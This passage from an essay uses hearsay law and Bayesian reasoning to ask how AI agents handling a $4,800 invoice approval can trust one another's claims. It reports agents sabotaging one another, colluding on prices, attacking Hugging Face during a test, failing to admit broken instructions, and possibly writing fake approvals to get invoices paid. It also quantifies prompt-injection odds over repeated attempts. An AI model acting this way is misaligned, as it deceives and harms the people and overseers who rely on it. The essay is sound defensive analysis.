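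An agent can wrongly grant requests even without an attacker. Kwon also wrote sessions in which Alice really had been an administrator but had since lost the role. When the correction came up in the same session, mem0 and LangMem both recorded it, and the agent made no wrong grants. When the correction happened elsewhere, the old note stayed in memory with no sign that it was out of date, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other.

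### Tags, distrust and a second source

Putting the warning back only partly fixes the problem. When Hu added an "unverified" tag to the end of notes that had lost theirs, approval of risky actions fell by 15 to 27 points but stayed far above its original level. A similar tag that Kwon attached to the false memory about Alice cut wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. The claim before the tag was still worded confidently, and the models often acted on it despite the tag.

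Stronger instructions can instead stop agents from acting on valid authorisation. Kwon told the agents that the stored clearance was unreliable and that they must not trust it. Wrong grants in the access test fell to zero on all five models because the agents referred every request to a person, even when the stored clearance was correct. Hu told monitors to accept only verified authorisation. This solved the problem on two Qwen models but made it worse on a smaller one, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected many safe requests whose authorisation was marked as verified. A payment agent told to doubt its own notes would be of little use to Dana if it asked her about every invoice.

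A second source worked much better. Kwon gave three models access to a staff directory with Alice's true clearance, and they decided every request correctly, with no wrong grants or unnecessary referrals to a person. The agents also followed the directory when the memory was a plain, confident statement, so the distrust instruction wasn't what made the difference. The test had only 30 requests per model, and Kwon designed the directory to be right every time, so the result doesn't cover a second source that is itself out of date. For Dana, the natural equivalent is a store of her signed approvals that no agent can rewrite. The payment agent could look up invoice 2207 there and ignore how confidently anyone had described it.

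### Newer models

Both experiments used constructed tasks and mostly older or smaller models. Most of Hu's monitors had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and three of Kwon's five main models date from 2024. Neither study shows how often these errors happen in real companies. Kwon found that stronger models were better at recognising expressions of doubt. GPT-5.4, the best in the study, wrongly granted access in only 5% of cases with hearsay wording such as "reportedly".

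Some evidence on newer models suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. They wrote pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that couldn't authorise anything, such as an outside document. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least some stored notes gave claims from the unauthorised source more authority than that source had. In the other, the model stored none of those claims.

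This happened in 5.2% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over the seven sets of instructions. When the researchers gave agents notes that had already lost their source, the agents took an unauthorised action 50.3% of the time. That second figure isn't the overall risk, because it covers only cases where the source was already lost.

The same study tested a fix. A model found the message that supported each note, and ordinary software then labelled the note according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. The label stayed with the note as separate data. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero across the whole process, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. That low success rate suggests that the agents often failed for reasons unrelated to the labels.

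Labels inside the text are less dependable. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared a doubt in brackets with the same doubt in a labelled field, such as "certainty: rumor". The field survived compression about 15 percentage points more often on two Claude models, but under tight space limits it survived only 30% of the time on one and 56% on the other. Hu found that one summariser kept a structured status field in about 10% of notes and another in more than 85%, though the first always kept the status when it was written in ordinary prose. If a model can rewrite a label, whether the label survives depends on which model rewrites it.

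Kwon compares the labelled field with grammar. In some languages, speakers can't state a fact without marking whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone else. In English this marking is optional, so a summary can easily cut it.

### Keeping the chain attached

Muslim scholars, like Anglo-American courts, have had to deal with relayed statements. Hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, spread through longer and longer chains of narrators after his death in 632. Scholars responded by requiring each report to carry its *isnad*, the list of people who had passed it on. They also compiled biographical works that graded the narrators for honesty and accuracy. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) applies this method to AI agents.

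In Raja's system, every claim keeps a record of each source, program and model that handled it. The basic rule for a chain of *n* narrators is

grade of the chain = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ),

where *g* is a narrator's grade, from reliable down to rejected. If Dana's assistant is reliable but the model that compacts its notes is weak, "Dana approved $4,800" gets a weak grade, however good the payment agent is. A chain with a missing step can't rise above weak either. Raja sees the same principle in Rule 805, under which each layer of hearsay needs its own exception.

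A court excludes a doubtful statement if it finds no exception. Raja's system normally keeps the statement along with its chain, and uses the grade and a separate check of the content to decide what to do next. The system holds a claim with a weak chain until another chain supports it. If a claim has a strong chain but contradicts existing knowledge, the system sends it to a person, because either the world has changed or something has gone wrong that the chain doesn't show. It automatically discards only claims that passed through a rejected narrator. Keeping doubtful claims suits software better than excluding them, because each one takes little storage and the payment agent may be able to check it later.

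Hadith scholars also distinguished narrators who repeated the exact words from those who conveyed the meaning. They often held the second group to a stricter standard, because their own understanding had become part of the report. An agent that forwards Dana's signed record is like the first kind of narrator, and one that writes "Dana is happy with the printing bill" is like the second. Hearsay law has no comparably clear rule for the passenger who remembers only the gist of what the mechanic said.

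Raja's own test gives the idea mixed support. It used 20,000 statements from physics textbooks, with errors added on purpose by four simulated narrators of different quality. The system blocked every claim that had passed through a rejected narrator, as its rules require. It also worked out suitable grades for three of the four narrators from their record of errors. It never graded the fourth, which made the most errors, because it had too little of that narrator's work to go on. None of the claims it released contained an added error, but it released no more than 4.8% of the claims in the main comparison, mainly because its content checker couldn't reach a verdict on most ordinary prose. That rate would be too low for a payment system.

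A chain of narrators also has to be genuine, and historians such as Joseph Schacht have questioned how much the traditional chains can prove about early reports. Agents can each sign their own link, which makes a chain much harder to invent afterwards. But the word "unverified" can still be dropped from a claim as it passes through a genuine chain of reliable agents. The payment agent therefore needs to know who handled the claim and, separately, whether anyone checked it.

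### Hearsay that no longer looks like hearsay

A defender of the courtroom analogy can point to the law's own rules on copies and summaries. Rule 1002 normally requires a party to produce the original document to prove what it contains, and Rule 1003 usually allows an exact duplicate instead. Rule 1006 allows a summary of records too long to examine in court, provided the other side can inspect the originals. Applied to agents, Rule 1006 would let the assistant send a summary as long as the payment agent could read Dana's exact words.

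That is good advice, though it comes from the rules on documents, not the hearsay rule. It also depends on someone having a reason to check the originals. An opposing lawyer reads them hoping to find a mistake, but an agent with a clear and confident summary has little reason to read them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that saving the full earlier text to a file did not consistently beat ordinary summaries on long tasks. For a payment of $4,800, the software should therefore fetch the signed record every time, rather than letting the agent decide whether the summary seems doubtful.

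The hearsay concern about layers becomes stronger among agents. When the passenger testifies that "the mechanic told the driver" something, everyone in court can hear that the knowledge came from someone else, and a lawyer can object. Rule 805 requires an exception for each layer, so it depends on the judge knowing how many layers there are. But when an agent reports that "Dana approved $4,800," the words are the same whether it read Dana's message or a summary of a note about another agent's guess.

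People also often remember a claim long after forgetting where they heard it. But a witness who is asked "How do you know?" will sometimes realise that they don't. After compaction, an agent asked the same question may have nothing to check its answer against, because the summary has replaced the only text that showed where the claim came from.

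## Do many agreeing messages count as many witnesses?

An agent that can't trace its own claim can still ask other agents whether they agree. Suppose the payment agent asks five agents that have each read Dana's correspondence, and all five say she approved the $4,800. Five people telling a court the same thing would usually make a much stronger case than one. But the five agents may be copies of one language model, and if the correspondence misled one copy, it probably misled the others too.

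Agents can exchange thousands of messages very quickly, but courts seldom face this problem on that scale. A trial has a limited number of witnesses, who testify one at a time, and the lawyers can ask each of them how they know what they say. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 611(a), the judge should control the questioning to avoid wasting time, and Rule 403 lets the judge exclude evidence that needlessly repeats what others have said.

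### Working out the odds

Assume that each agent is right 90% of the time. It reports an approval in 90% of the cases where Dana gave one, and in 10% of the cases where she didn't. Before it hears from anyone, the payment agent considers an approval as likely as not, which means odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply those odds by

P(all five report an approval | Dana approved) ÷ P(all five report an approval | Dana did not approve).

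A single report multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If the five agents make their mistakes independently, their reports together bring the odds to 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. If all five repeat one answer, the last four messages leave the odds at 9 to 1.

The payment agent usually won't know which of these is the case. Let *c* be the chance that all *n* agents repeat one answer, and *p* the chance that an agent is right. Starting from even odds,

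odds = [*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ] ÷ [*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With *c* at 50%, the top line is 0.45 + 0.295 = 0.745 and the bottom line is just over 0.05, so the odds are about 15 to 1.

| Chance that all five repeat one answer | Odds that Dana approved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59,049 to 1 |
| 1% | about 588 to 1 |
| 10% | about 62 to 1 |
| 50% | about 15 to 1 |
| 100% | 9 to 1 |

If five messages each have a 10% chance of being wrong, five separate mistakes would happen together once in 100,000 times. Even a 1% chance that the messages repeat a single source removes 99% of the apparent strength of their agreement, because a shared mistake can be rare and still be more likely than five separate ones.

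Asking more agents doesn't help much either. With *c* at 50%, three agreeing agents give odds of about 16 to 1 that their answer is right, five give 15 to 1, and twenty give only 10 to 1. Twenty independent agents would all be right just 12% of the time, so when twenty agree, the payment agent should suspect that they are all repeating one answer.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. The paper allowed for a small chance that the line-up biased every witness towards the suspect, perhaps because nobody else in it fitted the description. With a 1% chance of such a flaw and even odds of guilt at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. The paper also cites an ancient Jewish law under which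 the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted any defendant its judges unanimously found guilty.

### How often models share a mistake

The value of *c* matters a great deal, and experiments suggest that it is high. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses work in which students on a graduate course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hard multiple-choice science questions, 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% over all the questions, so strong agreement made an answer only slightly more likely to be right. A smaller version of the model answered less consistently and did slightly better.

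GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and newer models get far more of these questions right, so the 48% doesn't reflect current error rates. But the cause remains. All 50 answers come from the same model, and a misconception it picked up in training can appear in every one.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some of this overlap is probably because certain wrong answers tempt people and models alike. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

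The overlap was larger still on questions of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That is close to what Dana's agents must do when they decide whether "looks right" amounts to consent. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics,

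effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no panel of any size could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

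People share mistakes too, so human witnesses aren't independent either. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were about twice as independent as the models. The gap may be wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

If Dana's company can afford only two checkers, should it choose them from different families? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

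*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)],

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the checkers' error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Two independent checkers with error rates of 10% would both accept a false approval 1% of the time. In one set of tests on 15 open models, the correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. At those values, the two checkers would both accept the false approval 4.2% and 3.3% of the time. Halving both error rates within one family would do more, and bring the figure down to 2.0%.

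The measured benefit of mixing model families was about as small, and it disappeared with a second method of reading the models' verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues also found that, in the worst cases, 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false.

They propose a partial check that works without knowing the right answers. The payment agent could ask each checker whether Dana approved and, separately, whether she did not approve. A checker that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. But if both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, this check can't distinguish them from two checkers that are right.

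### Matching details

Lawyers give particular weight to witnesses who separately describe the same odd thing. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, explains why using the same kind of ratio as above. If two witnesses are both lying, the chance that they independently invent the same unusual story may be very small. Their combined testimony can therefore be stronger evidence than the two accounts weighed separately and added together.

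This reasoning depends on liars inventing different stories, and copies of a model often invent the same one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on one model had to build a computer game together. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two agents picked at random from the 30 both chose that name is 18/30 × 17/29, or about 35%. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

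If two copies of a model tell the payment agent that Dana approved the invoice "on Tuesday, after a call to the warehouse", their agreement about the call proves little. If the model tends to fill a gap in the record with that detail, both copies will tend to do so.

Courts try to stop witnesses from fitting their stories together. Under Rule 615, a party can have witnesses kept out of the courtroom while others testify, and the judge can also forbid anyone to tell them what was said. Separating agents is less effective, because copies acquired their common habits in training, before they saw Dana's mail. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, three to eight agents competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching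 a public list.

Contact between agents can add to the problem, because agents may treat what others are doing as a reason to do it too. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. One reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it".

Copies are still useful when they look at different evidence. Anthropic had copies of its Claude Mythos Preview model search software for security flaws. A group of 45 that shared a forum and chose their own targets found 266 flaws. Separate agents with assigned sections of code found 21, while generating about a quarter as much text. Only 12 flaws were on both lists. In Dana's case, five copies that read the same email thread have only one source, but if one copy read her sent mail and another looked up the signed record in the payment system,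 their agreement would be evidence from two sources.

### Three hundred attempts

Volume also helps anyone who wants to get a false approval through. Suppose an attacker hides a fake approval in an invoice, a form of prompt injection, and has a 1% chance of fooling the payment agent. If the attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ.

That comes to 50% after 69 attempts and about 95% after 300. To keep the attacker's overall chance at 1% over 300 attempts, Dana's company would have to reduce the risk per attempt to about 1 in 30,000.

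A judge who admitted one forged letter in a hundred would be doing fairly well, because a forger normally gets only one chance and the opponent has every reason to object. The rules on final judgments also usually stop someone who loses a lawsuit from bringing it again. The hearsay rule has no equivalent limit. It applies to each statement separately, however many others someone has already tried.

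Dana's company would have to build its own limit on repeated requests. For example, after three failed requests for invoice 2207, the gate could block any more until Dana had looked at them. Requiring her signature would help more, because an attacker without her key has practically no chance of forging it, even in hundreds of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the 95% is only a rough guide. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, 200 per scenario should have produced at least one success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. Only 13 had any, so the successes must have been concentrated in the scenarios where the model was weakest.

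Bunching is less reassuring when many companies use the same model. An attacker might send one message to 300 companies that run identical payment agents, each with a 1% chance of paying. If the agents fail independently, about three will pay. If they all react the same way, there is a 99% chance that none pays and a 1% chance that all 300 do. The expected number of payments is the same, but the attacker can improve those odds by buying access to the model, testing messages in private and sending only one that works, whereas someone forging evidence for a court has no copy of the judge to test it on.

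Agents can also overwhelm a system without any attacker. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about 1 in 20,000. Most of those requests presumably repeated earlier ones, so you can tell almost nothing from the total about how many jobs there were or how urgent they were. The run shows how quickly a payment agent could receive more messages than it can check.

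### One liar, or one agent that knows better

Agreement is weak evidence, but two of Anthropic's tests show why telling the payment agent to be more suspicious of everyone doesn't work.

In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions per episode about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find the liar by noticing whose reports contradicted the others. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

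The other test gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, but facts held by individual agents, taken together, showed that the other was right. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%.

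Both problems can look the same to the payment agent. Suppose three agents report that Dana approved the $4,800, and a fourth reports that she withdrew her approval at eleven o'clock. The fourth may be the lying scout, or it may be the only one that has seen her latest message. If the payment agent gives less weight to reports that disagree with the majority, it will resist the liar better but will also dismiss the one agent that has seen the withdrawal. If it gives such reports more weight, it will notice the withdrawal, but a single liar will be able to stop any payment.

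Suspicion can also start conflicts. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to convert, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Newer models were better at making peace, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

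The law mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't count witnesses. American judges commonly tell juries that one believable witness can outweigh several on the other side, and only a few rules still require a fixed number, such as the Constitution's requirement of two witnesses for treason. Anthropic similarly observes that courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. It adds that agents have no such institutions yet and no reputation to lose.

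The payment agent can still borrow the habit of asking what each report is based on. The fourth agent can point to a message that Dana sent at eleven, and the payment agent can look for it. If it finds the message, the three earlier reports of her approval don't matter, even if they were made honestly.

### Records by the thousand

The courtroom comparison offers a better way to handle large numbers of messages than anything so far in this section. Courts accept huge numbers of routine records under Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, without hearing from everyone who made an entry. They ask whether the process that produced the records is trustworthy.

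The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* point to routine, the business's own reliance on its records, and employees' duty to record things accurately. A custodian or other qualified witness must explain how the records were made or certify it in writing.

Edward Cheng and G. Alexander Nunn, two law professors, would take this further. In Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court*, Cheng argues that courts should test the process instead of looking for a human to question. Nobody calls the cashier to testify about a shop receipt, and a laboratory technician is unlikely to remember one sample among thousands. But he thinks business records now get "something of a free pass", because the other side has no real chance to find out whether, for example, the accounting software had a bug. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a similar approach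 in Rule 707, under which judges would screen machine output before trial much as they screen expert testimony.

This approach works well for some of the messages Dana's agents exchange. Suppose the warehouse scans every box on arrival and uses the scans to manage its own stock. Dana's company can compare a random sample of scans with the boxes on the shelves. If they match 99.9% of the time, the payment agent can accept a thousand scans without judging each one, even though a single program wrote them all. Sampling can also catch shared errors, because it checks the program against real boxes rather than other copies of itself.

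Two old cases show the exception's limits. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York court excluded a police report based on bystanders' statements. The officer had a duty to record accurately, but the bystanders had no duty to give him accurate information, and careful recording couldn't make up for that. An invoice agent that accurately logs a supplier's claim that "Dana approved this" is in the officer's position.

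In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered an account of a crossing accident that its driver had given before he died. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the railway had prepared the report for a lawsuit, not for running trains. Agents can easily produce records of this kind. If the invoice agent has information that the payment agent looks for an entry marked "approval confirmed", it may write that entry just to get the invoice paid, and the entry would be as regular as any other.

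An adversary can defeat the exception even when the process is honest and well tested. Suppose an audit finds that the invoice agent misread only ten of 10,000 ordinary invoices, which is a good reason to trust it with the next ordinary one. If an attacker works out what those ten had in common, perhaps a second currency in a footnote, the attacker can put that feature in every invoice they send. The 99.9% accuracy rate was measured on invoices from suppliers who weren't trying to find the agent's mistakes, so it can still hold for them while the agent misreads every invoice from the attacker.

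## What takes the place of the oath and cross-examination?

Most evidence in a trial comes from a witness under oath and open to cross-examination, and even a routine business record needs a person to vouch for how the business kept it. None of this applies to the agents that handle Dana's invoice.

### What an oath does

Rule 603 requires every witness to swear or affirm that they will testify truthfully, "in a form designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". Under federal perjury law, a witness who wilfully states something important that they don't believe can face up to five years in prison.

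An oath deters lies, partly through conscience and partly through fear of punishment. A witness who misremembers does not commit perjury, and neither does one whose answer is misleading but literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. The threat of a perjury charge works much better when someone can press the witness for a straight answer.

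In the brakes example, the passenger took an oath but the mechanic did not. If the passenger invented the conversation, prosecutors could charge the passenger with perjury. Hearsay law is concerned with the mechanic, the unsworn speaker whose words the passenger repeats. When the invoice agent reports "Dana approved $4,800", neither the agent nor Dana is under oath, so in this respect the agent's message is weaker than ordinary hearsay.

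Dana's company could tell every agent to promise honesty before it reports an approval. The instruction might change what a model writes. But the agent has no money or freedom to lose if it lies, and its next session may have no record of the promise. A model that writes "Dana approved" without any basis could just as easily write "I swear that Dana approved". The promise could do harm if the payment agent gave sworn wording extra weight, since anyone who plants text in an invoice can write the same words.

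### Four ways to discourage false claims

Training for honesty is the nearest substitute for conscience. In December 2025, OpenAI described an experiment in which a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model followed each answer with a "confession", a separate report on whether it had broken any instructions. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, however bad the answer was. Across the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it 4.4% of the time on average. Those tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent would misreport an approval.

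This kind of training reduces false reports before anyone relies on them, which no penalty can do. But it helps much less with honest mistakes. If the invoice agent misread Dana's "looks right" as consent, it has nothing to confess. The payment agent also can't tell how another company trained its model.

The company that deploys the agent bears the legal liability and, unlike the agent, has money to lose. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

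That case involved a careless error, which perjury law wouldn't cover, so liability applies to more of what goes wrong with agents than an oath would. Liability also gives a company a reason to test its agent and limit what the agent may claim. However, Dana would have to identify the responsible company, prove that the claim was false and pay for a lawsuit over $4,800. If her own company runs all three agents, there may be nobody to sue except a software supplier whose contract probably limits what it owes.

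Reputation is cheaper to enforce because nobody has to go to court. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established seller offer matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new accounts. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under the established name, which gives a seller with a good record a reason to protect it.

Agents have "no reputation to lose", as Anthropic puts it, but the companies behind them do. A shared record could show how often each company's agents had reported approvals that turned out to be false. This would discourage false reports from a printing company that hopes to send Dana invoices for years. It would do little to stop a fraudster who can open a new account each week, or who is honest on twenty small bills before cheating on a large one. The record can also mislead even if everyone is honest,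 because a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight and keep the old model's score.

Deposits deal with fraudsters who don't plan to stay. An agent's operator leaves money with a third party and forfeits it if the agent makes a false statement. The Ethereum cryptocurrency network already uses a version of this, in which operators who help confirm transactions must lock up funds and lose part of them if they sign two conflicting blocks of transactions. That rule is easy to enforce because the two signatures prove the offence, but if an agent falsely reports that "Dana approved $4,800", someone has to ask Dana to establish that the report is false.

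The size of the deposit depends heavily on how often that happens. Let *G* be what the operator gains from a lie, *D* the deposit, and *q* the chance that someone catches the lie and reverses the payment. On average, lying doesn't pay if

*qD* ≥ (1 − *q*)*G*, which means *D* ≥ *G*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

For a false claim worth $4,800, the figures are:

| Chance that someone catches the lie | Smallest deposit that removes the profit |
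|---|---|
| 90% | $533 |
| 50% | $4,800 |
| 10% | $43,200 |
| 1% | $475,200 |

Large deposits penalize honest operators for their agents' mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly reports an approval once in every 100 messages because it misreads something, and someone catches a tenth of these errors. With a deposit of $43,200 on each message, its operator would lose an average of $43.20 per message. Perjury law avoids this problem by punishing only deliberate falsehoods, but that test is very hard to apply to a language model.

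Liability, reputation and deposits all fail to penalize the liar when an outsider hijacks an honest company's agent with planted text. The outsider takes the $4,800 and the company pays the penalty, which gives it a reason to protect its agent better.

### Questioning an agent again

Cross-examination has a much better substitute, because an agent can be easier to test than a person. A human witness remembers earlier questions and can use them to prepare for later ones. Dana's company can save the invoice agent's state just before the agent writes "Dana approved $4,800", restore that state, and ask which message the agent relied on. The company can then restore the same state and ask a different question, and the agent won't remember the first.

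The company can also change what the agent has read and see whether its answer changes. Suppose the agent's input contains Dana's message "looks right" and an invoice with a hidden paragraph that claims her approval. The company runs the agent 20 times on each of four versions, with these invented results:

| Version of the input | Runs that report an approval | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
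| Original | 19 of 20 | The agent gives this answer fairly reliably |
| Dana's message deleted | 18 of 20 | The answer hardly depends on anything Dana wrote |
| Dana's message changed to "don't pay this yet" | 17 of 20 | The agent would report an approval even if she refused |
| Hidden paragraph deleted | 1 of 20 | The paragraph is producing the answer |

If a lawyer asks the passenger, "Would you have thought the brakes were bad if the mechanic had said nothing?", the passenger can only guess, whereas the test on the agent gives an actual result. That result is also better evidence than the agent's own account of its reasons, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its answer.

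If the invoice agent relied on the assistant, the company can restore and question the assistant in the same way. A court would have to find each earlier speaker and bring them in. The tests can't show what Dana meant by "looks right", so at the end of the chain someone has to ask her.

### When rerunning fails

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. If the invoice agent invents an approval in 5% of runs, 20 reruns have a 36% chance of missing the problem. The company would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Engineers can reduce the randomness if they run the model themselves, but many commercial services don't guarantee identical results. The saved state also has to include everything the agent read, because a web page or mailbox may have changed since.

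Companies also withdraw old models. If the model behind the invoice agent is gone, a test on its successor shows only how the successor behaves. Rule 804(b)(1) lets courts admit the earlier testimony of witnesses who have died or can't be found, if the party it hurts had a chance to question them at the time and a similar reason to do so. Dana's company could likewise test an agent before its model is withdrawn and keep the results.

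If the printing company runs the invoice agent, Dana's company can send it more questions but can't restore its state or read its instructions. The printing company could also change the agent before anyone tests it. Criminal defendants face a similar obstacle. Welton (2024) points out in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* that courts routinely refuse requests for a program's source code (the instructions its programmers wrote), even for kinds of software with known errors. Unlike a defendant, Dana's company can demand access in a contract before it accepts any invoices.

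The most difficult case is an agent that makes the same mistake every time. If the model takes "looks right" to mean "please pay", it may do so in all 59 runs. A person who is lying may contradict themselves under questioning, but an agent that consistently misreads a message isn't maintaining a lie, so questioning may not expose the error. The company could instead replace Dana's message with "the sums are correct, but I haven't decided whether to pay" and see whether the agent still reports an approval. However, it would have to suspect the misreading to know what to change.

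### Black box dangers

Evidence scholars have been working on the related problem of how a court should test a machine that can't take the witness stand. One case shows how courts usually respond. In 2003, officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said he had still been in Mexico. An officer had taken her position from a GPS device and entered the coordinates into Google Earth, which put a labelled marker on the American side.

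Lizarraga-Tirado argued that the marker was hearsay. The appeals court agreed that a marker placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay." But because a program had placed this one, the court treated it like physical evidence and left doubts about its accuracy to the rules on authentication.

Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), argues that evidence from a machine does depend on the machine's credibility. She describes "black box dangers" in place of the four hearsay dangers. A machine may give false results by design, express its result imprecisely, or analyse an event wrongly.

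All three could affect the invoice agent. If its training rewarded finished tasks, it might report approvals that nobody gave, which would be falsehood by design even though no programmer intended it. The word "approved" is imprecise if it could mean "checked" or "authorised". Reading $480 as $4,800 is an error of analysis. Roth also writes that machines don't suffer from memory loss, which was reasonable in 2017 but doesn't hold for agents that replace their records with summaries.

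Roth separates machines that make claims from machines that only carry a person's words, so an agent that writes "Dana approved $4,800" would count as a source. Some courts and scholars have treated the programmer as the real speaker in such cases, but she thinks the machine itself is a source, with many human influences. The developer of the invoice agent could explain how it works without knowing what it read on Tuesday.

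Roth models the dangers of machine evidence on those of hearsay, but she doesn't want a general rule that excludes risky machine evidence. The hearsay rule centres on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, none of which suits a machine. Courts turned to machines largely because human witnesses are unreliable. Many scholars already dislike the hearsay rule because it excludes so much useful evidence and because its exceptions rest more on tradition than on research.

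She would give jurors better information instead. Developers would test their software before anyone used it in a case. Litigants could test the machine on other inputs before trial, "much like posing hypotheticals to human experts", and obtain its earlier outputs, such as the stored data from a breath-alcohol machine. For Dana's company, the equivalent of those outputs would be a list comparing the approvals the invoice agent had reported with what Dana had actually decided. The list should be stored in a system the agent can't edit, for the same reason its own signed log isn't enough.

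### Testing processes instead of witnesses

In *Beyond the Witness* (2019), Cheng and Nunn argue for testing processes, and they distinguish evidence produced by a process from evidence produced by a person. They treat a laboratory's DNA profile as the product of a process, so they think the other side should receive error rates and detailed records instead of a witness to question. A forensic hair analyst should still face ordinary cross-examination, because they treat the analyst's opinion as the product of a person.

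In her response, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth supports most of their reforms but disputes the division. The DNA report also depended on human decisions, such as when to override the laboratory's standard settings. An arson-detection dog's reaction to a burnt carpet may reflect its training, its own judgement and unconscious signals from its handler. When an eyewitness picks a suspect from a set of photographs, jurors may learn more from how the police arranged the photographs than from hearing the witness questioned.

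Cheng and Nunn also disagree with Roth about *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a drug case in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a chemist's sworn certificate unless the chemist testified. The Court relied on the Constitution's Confrontation Clause, which gives people accused of crimes the right to confront the witnesses against them. Cheng and Nunn think the Court was wrong because the test result came from a standard process. Roth replies that the certificate also contained the chemist's personal assurance that the machine was clean and properly calibrated. She accepts that questioning the chemist in court may achieve little, and suggests requiring laboratories to keep and hand over their maintenance and contamination logs.

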